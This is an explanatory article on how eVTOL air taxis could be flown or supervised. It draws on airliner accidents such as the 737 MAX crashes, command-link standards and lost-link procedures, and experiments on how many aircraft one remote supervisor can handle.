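In the two 737 MAX accidents, the automation stayed on and repeatedly counteracted the crew's inputs. Lion Air 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft had MCAS, conventional software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle. Head notes that MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, and that this sensor failed on both flights.

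The pilots could override MCAS with a thumb switch that moved the tail surface back. But five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could start again, moving the surface for up to about nine seconds. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times. Each override worked, but preventing MCAS from moving the surface again required the third or fourth kind of intervention, which in this case meant using two cutout switches to disconnect the tail surface's electric motor.

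The day before, a different crew on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had used the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, which stopped MCAS but disabled the electric motor too. The aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the backup handwheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

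Head reports that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, yet told airlines nothing about MCAS until after the first crash. The crews also faced a shaking control column and conflicting warnings about speed and height. An eVTOL pilot with a "vision off" switch would be better placed than those crews only if the pilot knew which symptoms meant it should be used and the switch left everything else working.

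While others wanted to give pilots more control after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Justin Paines, then Joby's chief test pilot, told an industry conference that designers should avoid partial automation and protect the pilot fully, even in failures. His argument is reasonable for handling errors, but the MAX's MCAS software was itself meant as a protection, and it caused the accidents by acting on false data.

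### Skills that pilots seldom use

Automation can also weaken the skills that pilots need when it fails. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were still fairly good, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who reported letting their minds wander more often did worse.

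Those pilots had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Someone trained only on simplified controls would have no hand-flying skill to recover. If the aircraft drops to its simpler control law once every 2,000 flight hours, a pilot who flies 500 hours a year will have to use that law outside training about once every four years, without warning and possibly close to the ground.

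Regular simulator practice can fill much of this gap, as can occasional flights with the simpler control law in calm weather and at a safe height. Both reduce the training savings expected from simplified operations, so an operator who wants those savings should leave the simpler law to another computer.

### Whether the pilot does better than the machine

Accidents and near-accidents show pilots doing both better and worse than the machine.

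In October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas 72 twice pitched its nose down over the Indian Ocean, injuring at least 119 people, because one of its computers had sent false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The pilots pulled the nose back up and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia. They could see that the aircraft was flying normally, which was evidence the computers didn't have. They also had 37,000 feet in which to recover, while an eVTOL pilot over a landing pad might have only 100 feet.

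Four months later, the captain of Colgan Air 3407, a turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, let the aircraft become too slow. When a warning shook the control column, he wrongly pulled the nose up. An automatic system then pushed the column forward to prevent a stall, and he pulled against it. Fifty people died in the crash. The aircraft would have had a far better chance of recovering if he had let the system lower the nose.

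The landing of US Airways Flight 1549, which all 155 people on board survived, combined a pilot's judgment with flight control software. After birds damaged both engines in January 2009, Chesley Sullenberger chose to land on the Hudson River, which no onboard system would have suggested. In the last seconds he held the stick back, and the Airbus's software kept the wing from stalling.

In these cases, people did better when the machine had false data or no suitable goal, and worse when their own handling was the danger. With a learned component, the pilot also may not know whether strange behaviour is an error or a good response to something the pilot has not noticed. For example, a pilot who overrides a swerve could steer the aircraft back into the drone it was avoiding.

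We cannot tell from famous cases how often the pilot does better than the automation, or the reverse, because a pilot's small correction on an ordinary flight may leave no record. Neogi and colleagues call for more research into how well people working with such automation can handle unforeseen dangers.

### The case for keeping a pilot aboard

A pilot on board perceives the flight directly and does not need a radio link to control the aircraft. The pilot can also deal with unplanned events, such as a crowd running onto the pad or a passenger unbuckling a seatbelt to reach for the door.

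The case against a pilot on board starts with weight and cost. For example, leaving a 90 kg pilot out of a 2,000 kg eVTOL would cut hover power by nearly 7%, since hover power rises with weight raised to the exponent 1.5. Alternatively, the operator of a five-seat aircraft could sell five seats instead of four. Head reports that the consultancy McKinsey estimated a piloted flight could cost up to twice as much per passenger-kilometre as an autonomous one.

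The other reply is that pilots cause accidents. Dietrich estimates that pilots lose control about once every 100,000 flight hours, and argues that envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within its limits, could prevent most of these accidents. His figure is a good reason not to rely on manual handling. It is much weaker evidence against having a pilot who only chooses where to land while software handles the aircraft, and it doesn't count the accidents that pilots prevent.

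### EASA's study of smaller airliner crews

EASA has examined a related question for airliners, whose manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly during cruise while the other slept, and eventually having only one pilot on board. In a study EASA published in 2025, a research consortium concluded that with current cockpit designs nobody could adequately show that flying with one pilot in cruise is as safe as flying with two. Its concerns included tiredness, grogginess after waking, toilet breaks, a pilot falling ill unnoticed, and having no colleague to check for mistakes. EASA turned instead to improving cockpits for two pilots.

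Some of the study's findings do not transfer to an air taxi. Tiredness in a long cruise and grogginess after a nap matter little on a fifteen-minute flight, although a pilot who makes twenty such flights in a day may tire in other ways. The study also covered today's airliner cockpits, and a new aircraft with unified controls and automatic landing might do better. It compared two pilots with one, so it does not show whether one is safer than none.

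The loss of cross-checking does apply to eVTOLs, because a lone pilot who misreads a mode has no second pilot to notice the mistake. The risk of sudden illness also applies. Aviation doctors commonly accept a 1% chance a year that an airline pilot becomes incapacitated, which is about one in a million per hour. Aerofugia's engineers give one catastrophic failure in 100 million flight hours as acceptable, a rate about 100 times lower. To meet that rate with one pilot on board, the aircraft would have to land safely by itself in more than 99 of every 100 cases of pilot incapacitation.

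## What a remote operator can command, and what happens when the link fails

If the only pilot on board falls ill, a person on the ground might take over. Ground operators add no weight to the aircraft, and a colleague can relieve them when they tire. But they depend on the command link, the radio or satellite connection that carries commands to the aircraft and sends back its status. The effect of a slow or broken link depends on what the operator is trying to command.

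### Steering, choosing a path and giving orders

A remote pilot steering with a stick watches how the aircraft responds and continuously corrects it. Delay makes this harder because the picture shows where the aircraft was a moment ago. If the aircraft has already begun to level out when the pilot sees it banking, the pilot's correction can tip it the other way. For years the US Air Force had local crews take off and land its Predator and Reaper drones and distant crews fly the rest of the mission, because the satellite delay made steering near the ground difficult.

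An operator can select a path by choosing a new route or setting a heading and altitude, and leave the steering to the aircraft. In cruise, a delay of a second or two rarely matters. High-level orders such as hold, divert or land let the aircraft choose the path as well, and can usually arrive several seconds late unless they are needed at once, such as an order to cancel a landing in the last few metres.

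Orders also differ in what happens if the link fails just after the aircraft receives them. "Land at the north pad" ends with the aircraft on the ground, but "fly east at 1,500 feet" has no set endpoint. Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility*, written with Wisk, addresses this by having the aircraft always keep a path back to its route, even while it follows a heading from the ground.

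### What the operator sees and hears

In Boeing's plan, the operator's screens show the aircraft's position against its planned path, along with its technical condition, remaining energy and the wind. The operator sets heading and altitude on a panel like an autopilot's.

The operator also needs to know whether this information is current. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, adopted standards for the command links of remotely piloted aircraft in 2021, and they became applicable on 26 November 2026. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025) reproduces them. The ground station must show the link's quality in real time and alert the pilot if the quality drops too low or the monitoring system fails.

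The standards also give flight control messages the highest priority, followed by urgent collision-avoidance messages and air traffic control, with routine status reports near the bottom. As a link fails, an operator may therefore still be able to send a command after losing some of the information needed to choose the right one.

Air traffic controllers can talk to the operator through the aircraft. Its radio receives them on the normal frequency, and the command link carries their voices to the ground station. Controllers can then treat the aircraft much like any other, but the relay adds delay, according to a standards summary on GlobalSpec. If the link fails, the operator also stops hearing the controller. Boeing's plan allows for ground radios or an internet voice network instead, which don't have to relay voices through the aircraft.

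### Passing control to another ground station

Operators hand over aircraft when a shift ends or when one emergency needs their full attention. Under the ICAO standards, the receiving station must first confirm that its own link to the aircraft is good enough.

A handover between control consoles can go wrong even when the link is good. In April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console froze and he switched control to the one beside it. US accident investigators at the NTSB found that a lever on the second console had previously adjusted the camera. After the switch, it controlled the engine, and its position cut off the fuel. The pilot had not followed the checklist for matching the two consoles' levers.

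The remote operator could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, which started with a climb. The aircraft had no engine power, so it kept descending. Nobody was hurt, but the procedure could not have saved passengers, because it assumed a working engine.

### Measuring the link

Engineers describe a command link by its delay, availability, continuity and integrity. The definitions below paraphrase those in the UK CAA's *C2 Link policy concept for SAIL 1 to 3 consultation* (2025), which covers lower-risk drones. The delay, availability and continuity figures come from *A Survey of Wireless Networks for Future Aerial COMmunications (FACOM)* (2021), which cites the standards bodies RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe.

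| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | How long a message takes to get through | At most 0.155 s (RTCA) or 0.3 s (EUROCAE); up to 5 s if the aircraft makes its own flight decisions |
| Availability | The chance that an operator can start sending a message when needed | Above 99.976% (RTCA) |
| Continuity | The chance that a message gets through in time once the operator has started sending it | Above 99.9% (RTCA) |
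| Integrity | The chance that a delivered message contains an undetected error | No number; for lower-risk drones, the UK CAA proposes to accept standard internet error checks |

*Reliability and Delay Analysis of 3-Dimensional Networks with Multi-Connectivity* (2023) gives a stricter reliability figure of 99.999% for steering eVTOLs from the ground, with a maximum delay of 10 to 150 milliseconds. ICAO was still developing its own performance requirements when it reported to a 2023 conference of the ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies.

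To see what delay means in practice, take an aircraft cruising at 120 knots, the top of the range in Boeing's plan. It covers 62 metres a second. If pictures take 0.3 seconds to reach the pilot and commands take 0.3 seconds to return, the aircraft travels

62 × (0.3 + 0.3) ≈ 37 metres

between filming a crane and receiving the order to turn, even if the pilot reacts instantly. If the pilot takes two seconds to react, the distance is about 160 metres. A divert order that arrives five seconds late costs 310 metres, which is usually acceptable in cruise. On a slow approach at 10 metres a second, the same five seconds cost 50 metres, more than the gap between the two pads in the earlier example.

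Availability is harder to interpret because it is an average. At 99.976%, the link is down for an average of about 0.9 seconds per flight hour. A fleet flying 125 hours a day would have 108 seconds of outage a day, which could be hundreds of brief, harmless interruptions or nearly two minutes without contact for a single aircraft.

Using several links makes a loss of connection less likely. *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in Challenging Terrain* (2024), by uAvionix, which makes such equipment, describes a test of three links at once over Flathead Lake in Montana, with the final data collected using a Cessna 182. A dedicated aviation radio was available 90.19% of the time, a mobile network 97.37% and a satellite link 98.51%. Software that switched to the best link raised combined availability to 99.98%.

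If the three links had failed independently, their combined availability would have been

1 − (0.0981 × 0.0263 × 0.0149) ≈ 99.996%

so the actual outage was about five times longer than independence predicts. Mountains may have blocked more than one link at a time, or switching may have taken a moment. Tall buildings could have a similar effect on an air taxi, so an operator cannot simply multiply the links' failure rates together.

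### Lost link from detection to landing

A link often degrades before it fails. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, compares this to a phone call breaking up as a train enters a tunnel. Equipment on the aircraft and in the ground station detects when messages arrive late, damaged or not at all.

The aircraft then waits in case the link recovers. An ICAO working paper that the NASA researchers cite sets this wait at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and four minutes elsewhere, unless local rules differ. A short wait would turn many brief interruptions into emergencies, while a long one leaves the aircraft flying with nobody able to redirect it. Boeing expects a typical air taxi trip to be 30 to 60 nautical miles, so if the 30-second limit also applied around eVTOL landing sites, it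 would cover nearly all of each flight. An aircraft could still complete the last part of its landing within those 30 seconds.

If the link does not recover, the aircraft treats it as lost and changes its transponder code to 7400, which alerts controllers on their radar screens. In Boeing's plan, the operator also contacts controllers through a separate channel to confirm what the aircraft will do. An FAA study of controllers handling cruising traffic recommended telling them about a lost link within two minutes and giving them the aircraft's route at least four minutes before its first turn. At 120 knots, an aircraft covers about 15 kilometres in four minutes, which could be most of a short city flight. Air taxi operators would therefore have to agree lost-link routes with controllers before take-off.

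Once the link is lost, the aircraft follows a route stored in its memory. Under RTCA's US guidance for arrivals, it continues as far as controllers last cleared it, flies to the start of the published approach in its flight plan and lands. This route is predictable but can still disrupt other traffic. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 flights of an uncrewed Cessna Caravan into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, among traffic recorded on one January morning in 2022. The standard lost-link route from the south-east led straight over Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport.

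The typical flight on that route came within three nautical miles and 1,000 feet of six other aircraft. It would have come that close to five on its original route and three on a detour around the busy area. The recorded aircraft could not move out of the way, so these figures measure the amount of traffic that controllers would have to redirect, not how many collisions were likely. They suggest that lost-link routes need to be checked against local traffic. But a detour may use energy that a battery-powered eVTOL needs for landing.

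The choice of landing site depends on equipment as well as distance. The NASA researchers assumed that an uncrewed aircraft would need the most precise type of instrument landing system, because nobody on board could look for the runway. Alliance had it at only one runway end, so every simulated flight had to land there. An eVTOL needs an unoccupied pad within range that has suitable guidance. Boeing plans to arrange landing sites along the whole route with the people who manage them. If a pad becomes blocked after the link fails, the aircraft must detect this itself or receive the information through a separate connection to the site.

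If the link comes back, the ICAO standards require the remote pilot to take a deliberate action before control returns to the ground, so that the aircraft does not suddenly leave a route that controllers have cleared.

### Finishing the flight without the ground

Lost-link plans for uncrewed aircraft can include places to end the flight deliberately if recovery is impossible, according to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a flight-training reference. An operator may accept losing a cargo drone in an empty field, but cannot plan to crash an aircraft with passengers aboard. A passenger aircraft therefore must be able to navigate, avoid traffic, find a clear pad and land by itself from any point in the flight.

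Boeing's plan assumes that it can, even if it must also deal with an engine problem or the loss of satellite positioning. EASA's *RPAS Command and Control (C2) Datalink* (2016), a set of certification conditions, treats a link that cannot be restored as the loss of the pilot's ability to control the aircraft, and requires designers to assess that risk.

Remote oversight is a limited safeguard because, if only a person on the ground can correct an error, the passengers' safety depends on the link working at that moment. Suppose the software makes an error that the operator must correct once in 100,000 flights, and the link is down 0.024% of the time. If the two problems are unrelated, they coincide about 2.4 times in a billion flights. But if the cause of the software error also cuts the link in one in ten cases, they coincide once in a million flights, about 400 times as often. An electrical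 fault could cause both problems, as could radio interference that blocks satellite positioning as well as the link.

While the link works, a remote operator can learn that police have closed a landing site, choose a pad near a hospital for a sick passenger, or cancel an approach to the wrong pad. If the link fails, an aircraft approaching the wrong pad will land there unless something on board detects the mistake, so manufacturers need to test how the aircraft handles such errors with the link switched off.

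### Jamming and forged commands

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one, and encryption cannot prevent it. A jammed aircraft loses its link, but jamming can also affect every aircraft in an area at once and may block satellite positioning. Using links on different frequencies makes jamming harder. An attacker may still be able to trigger the lost-link procedure at an inconvenient moment, so that procedure must be safe to begin at any point in the flight.

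A forged command can be more dangerous than a failed link because the aircraft may obey it. To prevent this, the ground station can attach to each message a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker might still record a genuine "land now" order and resend it later, so the aircraft also needs time stamps or message numbers to recognise old orders. The ICAO standards require that the aircraft can confirm at any time that an authorised station is controlling it.

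Some links run partly over the public internet. The UK CAA notes that this makes them cheaper to expand but exposes them to more attacks, including floods of traffic and attempts to intercept messages.

These defences do not help if an intruder gains control of a genuine ground station. The aircraft could reject any order, whoever sent it, that would fly it into a building or beyond its battery range. But the same rule could block an honest operator who knows that the aircraft's map or battery reading is wrong.

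### Wisk, EHang, Reliable Robotics and Elroy Air

Companies divide the work between the ground and the aircraft in different ways.

| Company | Person on the ground | What the person commands | On board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisk (planned service) | Supervisor | Route, heading, altitude or landing site | Passengers only |
| EHang | Command-centre staff | Monitoring of preset routes, with remote intervention | Passengers without flight controls |
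| Reliable Robotics (tests) | Remote pilot | The automated flight of one aircraft | Safety pilot |
| Elroy Air (Louisiana flights) | Remote pilot, according to the FAA | Unclear from public accounts | Cargo only |

Wisk's *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight* describes supervisors who would talk to air traffic control, monitor the flight and, if necessary, send the aircraft to another landing site. They would not be remote pilots, and other staff would look after the passengers. In the plan Wisk wrote with Boeing, the supervisor accepts or rejects the flight plan before departure and can override the aircraft while the link works. The aircraft makes urgent collision-avoidance manoeuvres without waiting for approval. This arrangement tolerates delay well, but the supervisor can do little about an error that needs immediate steering. The supervisor may also have other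 aircraft to watch.

EHang already flies passengers without a pilot on board. Its aircraft exchange data with a command centre over mobile networks, and the company says staff there can intervene remotely. That could mean steering the aircraft or triggering a preset action such as landing, and only the preset action would tolerate much delay. Mobile coverage in the air needs checking on each route. The UK CAA considers 4G suitable for drones only up to about 120 metres above the ground. Because EHang's passengers have no flight controls, nobody can fly the aircraft if the software goes wrong while the link is down.

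Reliable Robotics uses a remote pilot and, in most of its tests, a safety pilot on board. NASA describes a flight in which the company's remote pilot directed a Cessna Caravan from Mountain View, California, more than 50 miles away. As with Joby's Caravan, tests with a safety pilot cannot show how well the remote pilot would cope alone. Reliable Robotics has also flown with nobody on board, for about 12 minutes in November 2023.

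Unmanned Systems Technology's *Reliable Robotics Advances Safety-Critical UAS Datalinks* (2026) reports that Reliable Robotics combines Iridium and Viasat satellite links with ground radios from uAvionix for busy areas such as airports. The article calls the satellite links fast, but a signal relayed by a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, takes about 0.24 seconds each way before any equipment adds delay, which exceeds RTCA's 0.155-second limit. This delay matters little when the pilot is choosing a route but much more when steering.

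Elroy Air's flights in Louisiana carried cargo but no people. The FAA (2026) called the aircraft "remotely piloted", while Elroy's chief executive called the flights "autonomous" in the same announcement. Both descriptions can be true if a remote pilot supervised an aircraft that flew itself. Accounts also differ on who operated the aircraft. AIN's review of the year names the helicopter company Bristow as the operator, but AIN's *Elroy Air Flies First Uncrewed Logistics Demonstrations under eIPP* (2026) describes Elroy flying it in collaboration with Bristow.

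The Next Web's *The FAA just let a pilotless cargo plane fly* reports that the route passed over houses and that air traffic control handled the aircraft alongside other traffic. Those are realistic conditions, but Elroy declined to tell AIN how many flights it made, how far they went or whether the aircraft flew beyond the operator's sight. An operator who can see the aircraft has a second source of information if the link fails, so without that last detail the flights are weak evidence about supervising an air taxi across a city.

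### Sharing the passengers' fate

A crash that kills the passengers will probably also kill a pilot on board, but not a remote operator. In *Remote control*, Joslin, who teaches aeronautics at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, argues that this can make remote pilots more willing to take risks. Joslin quotes recordings from US military drone accidents in which the crews sound oddly detached. In one, a crew member says, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky."

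The crews in these recordings knew that their aircraft was empty, and they might behave differently with a family on board. Treating an empty drone as expendable can be sensible. Like remote operators, air traffic controllers are not in danger if an aircraft crashes, and airlines rely on them every day. A calm tone may even help in an emergency, since fear can impair a pilot's thinking.

The experiments Joslin cites are better evidence. Remote pilots manoeuvred less aggressively when their ground station moved with the aircraft. Joslin attributes this to a sense of shared fate and suggests adding vibration, engine noise and even the smell of smoke, along with suitable selection and training. But pilots can also feel from the movement how hard the aircraft is turning, so they may have flown more gently because they had better information. The remedy would then still work, but the objection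 about motivation would be weaker.

A pilot who shares the passengers' fate may still not protect them. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Joslin suggests that someone on the ground might have prevented the crash by disabling the cockpit controls and flying the aircraft remotely. Such a system would also let anyone who broke into the ground station lock out an honest pilot.

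## How many aircraft one person can supervise

A remote operator can rescue an aircraft only if they are not busy with something else. This is easy to arrange when several people watch one aircraft, as on Joby's Caravan flights, but Wisk plans to have each supervisor oversee three aircraft.

### Neglect, interaction and waiting

Fan-out is an estimate of how many similar vehicles one person can handle. It combines neglect time, which is how long an aircraft can fly acceptably without anyone's attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to understand its problem and deal with it. Olsen and Goodrich developed the estimate in 2003, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms.

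Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time. This is how long an aircraft needs attention without getting it, because the person is busy with another aircraft or has not noticed the problem. The estimate becomes

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A supervisor who can leave each aircraft alone for 9 minutes and needs 1 minute to deal with it can supervise 10 aircraft (a fan-out of 10) if none has to wait. If aircraft wait 2 minutes on average, the fan-out falls to 4.

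Even without waits, one person could supervise at most ten such aircraft, because ten would fill every minute of the supervisor's time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit would mean supervising no more than seven aircraft in this example.

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they had to queue behind another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not realised they needed help. Counting these waits cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The reduction was 36% for the most automated version, in which the drones acted by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within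 30 seconds.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But the gap between the two kinds of waiting is large, and it matters for learned components because their errors may not trigger an alert.

Researchers still calculate fan-out without counting the waits. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used this method to choose fleet sizes. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds, taking manual control took 38, and launching a recharged drone took 5. Each drone needed one of these tasks about every 263 seconds, and about half of the tasks were launches, which gives a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones.

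### Two emergencies at once

Fan-out is built from averages, and emergencies do not arrive at average intervals. Suppose each aircraft independently needs urgent help 2% of the time. Its neglect time is then 49 times its interaction time, which gives a fan-out of 50. With n aircraft, the chance that two or more need help at the same moment is

1 − 0.98ⁿ − n × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹

| Aircraft per supervisor | Two or more need help together | When one needs help, at least one other does too |
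|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12% of the time | 4% |
| 10 | 1.6% of the time | 17% |
| 50 | 26% of the time | 63% |

Overlaps are about 14 times as common with ten aircraft as with three, because ten aircraft form 45 pairs and three form only three. The last column matters most to a passenger in trouble. If the supervisor always dealt with the other aircraft first, the chance that the supervisor would be free when that passenger needed help would be 96% with three aircraft and 83% with ten.

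As each aircraft needs urgent help less often, the chance that several need it at once falls sharply. If each of ten aircraft needed urgent help 0.2% of the time, two or more would need it at once only about 0.02% of the time.

### When the whole fleet needs help

That calculation assumes that aircraft run into trouble independently. But a storm, a closed landing site or a satellite navigation outage can affect every aircraft in a city. If such events took up 0.1% of flying time, they would cause about five times as many overlaps among ten of the better aircraft as coincidence does, and all ten could need help at once.

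The supervisor then has a queue. Suppose a gust front closes the landing sites of ten of the 2,000 kg eVTOLs from the earlier battery example, and each diversion takes the supervisor a minute. If all ten are already hovering, each has about three and a half minutes before it can no longer reach another pad, so only three would get their orders in time. If all ten are still flying on their wings, each can circle for nearly 12 minutes, so all of them would get their orders in time. However, the nearest free pads may fill up before then, which would make the later diversions harder to plan.

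Shared software can cause a less visible problem, because every aircraft in a fleet may carry the same frozen neural network. If low sun makes one aircraft misread a landing pad, the next one on that approach may misread it too, so adding aircraft doesn't average out such errors.

When several aircraft have the same problem, the supervisor may be able to address it with one order to all of them. Telling every aircraft to stay in cruise takes no longer than telling one. "Land now" is much less suitable for a whole fleet, because several aircraft might choose the same pad.

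### The NASA–Wisk simulation

In July 2026, Wisk (2026) announced that it had tested its planned ratio of one supervisor to three aircraft in a simulation with NASA. The two organisations connected Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to Future Flight Central, a full-scale control tower simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The simulated aircraft followed set instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometres apart, alongside ordinary traffic.

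NASA supplied the air traffic controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures and spoke directly to Wisk's supervisors. Brinkmann reports in the magazine Aerospace America that the tests ran for four days. They included missed approaches, landings at alternative sites, and cases in which one supervisor had more than one emergency at a time.

The teams recorded how quickly supervisors answered the radio, how long tasks were delayed, how well supervisors understood the situation and how hard they were working. They measured workload with two established rating scales, NASA's Task Load Index and the Bedford scale.

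Wisk says the simulation "substantiates the feasibility" of the ratio, but it has released only the test's design and its own conclusion. The announcement contains no response times, workload scores or error counts, and Wisk declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it simulated. The company also did not say when the work might move to real aircraft, according to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026). The most useful missing figure is how long the third aircraft waited when the other two had problems. It would also help to know whether any scenario included an error that the aircraft did not report.

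### What other experiments found

Monk, Rorie and colleagues published such figures from an earlier NASA experiment in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. They had 15 military drone pilots control one, three and five simulated Reaper-type aircraft. In each 40-minute run, the pilots sent the aircraft to circle over a series of targets and steered them away from other traffic when an alert sounded.

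| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which an aircraft came too close to another | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Extra time spent circling after a task was complete | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Tasks completed per run | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Pilots handled nearly all the conflicts, whatever the number of aircraft. They took about 15 seconds to respond to a single conflict involving an aircraft they were not looking at. When two aircraft had conflicts at once, pilots took about 30 seconds to respond to the one they were not looking at. Some did not know about the second conflict until its alert became more urgent.

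The pilots did much worse at tasks without an alarm. No alarm sounded when an aircraft had circled long enough, and pilots supervising five aircraft were more than three minutes late in moving it on. Circling too long is harmless in itself, but a supervisor of learned software would also have to catch some errors without an alarm. The pilots said they could comfortably manage at most about three aircraft.

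The ratio also depends on what the supervisor must do for each aircraft. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes an experiment with remote operators of automated road vehicles, in which stopped vehicles waited longer as requests for help increased. Waits were shortest when the operator planned a path for the vehicle and longest under a method called trajectory guidance.

Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, has some of the most independent aircraft in service. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had six Wing pilots supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth in two one-hour sessions. About 30 drones were in the air in the first session and an average of 76 in the second. Workload, estimated from body sensors and eye tracking, never reached the overload range. The researchers conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft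 make pilots perform worse.

That conclusion is too broad for an air taxi. Wing's drones fly their deliveries without help. The pilots could only pause new launches or order drones to land, and the researchers left the landing order out of the test. They also designed the encounters with crewed aircraft so that no pause would be necessary. Therefore, nobody had to rescue one drone while another waited, and the pilots' work barely depended on the number of drones.

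The test did include one event that required action and affected the whole fleet. A weather report changed to conditions in which the pilots should have paused launches. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not paused them after about two minutes, and three still had not after nearly six. They did better in the second session, despite having more drones, probably because they had learned to expect the change. As in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the delay came from failing to notice the problem.

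Large aircraft that need frequent radio calls are harder to supervise. In a wildfire simulation described in Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, certified pilots each supervised four large firefighting aircraft while following a coordinator's spoken instructions. They managed the aircraft successfully but performed worse when they had to avoid other traffic, especially when two aircraft entered the area at the same time from different directions.

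According to the m:N Working Group (2025), Adams told its July 2025 meeting of researchers, regulators and companies that communication, rather than the number of aircraft, drove changes in workload. An air taxi supervisor who talks to controllers for three aircraft has a job more like the wildfire pilots' than the delivery pilots'.

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center tried to find an upper limit by showing operators still pictures of a control screen with ten aircraft. The operators worried that they couldn't pay attention to everything on it. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task", as Aerospace America reported in January 2026. There is too little evidence to support one consultant's conclusion that four is the practical limit, since nobody supervised ten moving aircraft, and Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers,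 said the number depends on what the operator has to do.

### Ratios, handoffs and aircraft that can wait

The simplest safeguard is a fixed ratio of aircraft to supervisors. Under US rules for small drones, nobody may control, command or act as visual observer for more than one at a time without a waiver, as *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating such operations, explains. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but three aircraft in calm cruise need far less attention than three approaching a city in gusts. An operator could instead set a maximum for good conditions and lower it when the weather worsens or several landings are due together.

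Another option is to hand an aircraft in trouble to someone who is supervising no others. Politowicz told the working group that at Langley, an operator would pass an "unhealthy" aircraft to a colleague, who could then concentrate on it. The decision would also depend on whether the problem is quick to solve or needs sustained attention, since handing over a one-minute task might take longer than doing it.

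A handoff has its own dangers. The new pilot has not seen the problem develop, and the Predator crash in Arizona began with a switch between consoles. The supervisor can instead keep the aircraft in trouble and hand off the healthy ones, which can better tolerate a slow handoff. This is practical with two healthy aircraft but much harder with nine. In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff asked experts to talk through handoff scenarios. This method is good for finding problems but cannot measure how long a handoff takes under pressure.

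A supervisor can hand off an aircraft only if somebody is free to take it. Suppose three supervisors have ten aircraft each, with three reserve pilots in the same room. If each aircraft independently needs urgent help 2% of the time, more than three will need it simultaneously only about 0.3% of the time. Counting the reserve pilots, the centre would have one person for every five aircraft, though the reserve pilots could do other work that they can drop immediately. But a storm that affected all 30 aircraft would overwhelm all six people.

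Limits on launches address that case better. A centre could limit the number of aircraft in the air to what its staff could divert before the batteries ran low, and stop launching when a storm approached. It could also stagger arrivals. But the supervisor may be the wrong person to rearrange the schedule during flights. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the software predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Operators using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed drones that already needed help.

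Aircraft are also easier to supervise if they can wait safely, as a winged eVTOL can before it slows to a hover. A wingless eVTOL has to land soon, whether or not the supervisor is ready. The supervisor's workload should therefore depend on the shortest time an aircraft can safely wait, which average neglect time predicts poorly. Waiting does not help if the aircraft has not detected the error.

### What a higher ratio saves

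The economic case is that one salary covers more flights. Annie Cheng, who manages Wisk's operations programme, told Brinkmann that not needing a pilot for each aircraft lowers operating costs, and AIN reports that Wisk considers the 1:3 ratio essential to affordable fares. NASA says the US fleet of large cargo aircraft should grow significantly through 2044 while pilots remain in short supply.

Most of the saving in supervision costs comes from the first few aircraft. Suppose a supervisor costs $150 an hour and all the aircraft are flying. Going from one aircraft to three cuts the supervision cost per flight hour from $150 to $50, and going from three to ten cuts it to $15. On a fifteen-minute flight with four passengers, the first change saves about $6 a passenger and the second about $2. Going from three to ten also makes overlapping emergencies about 14 times as common.

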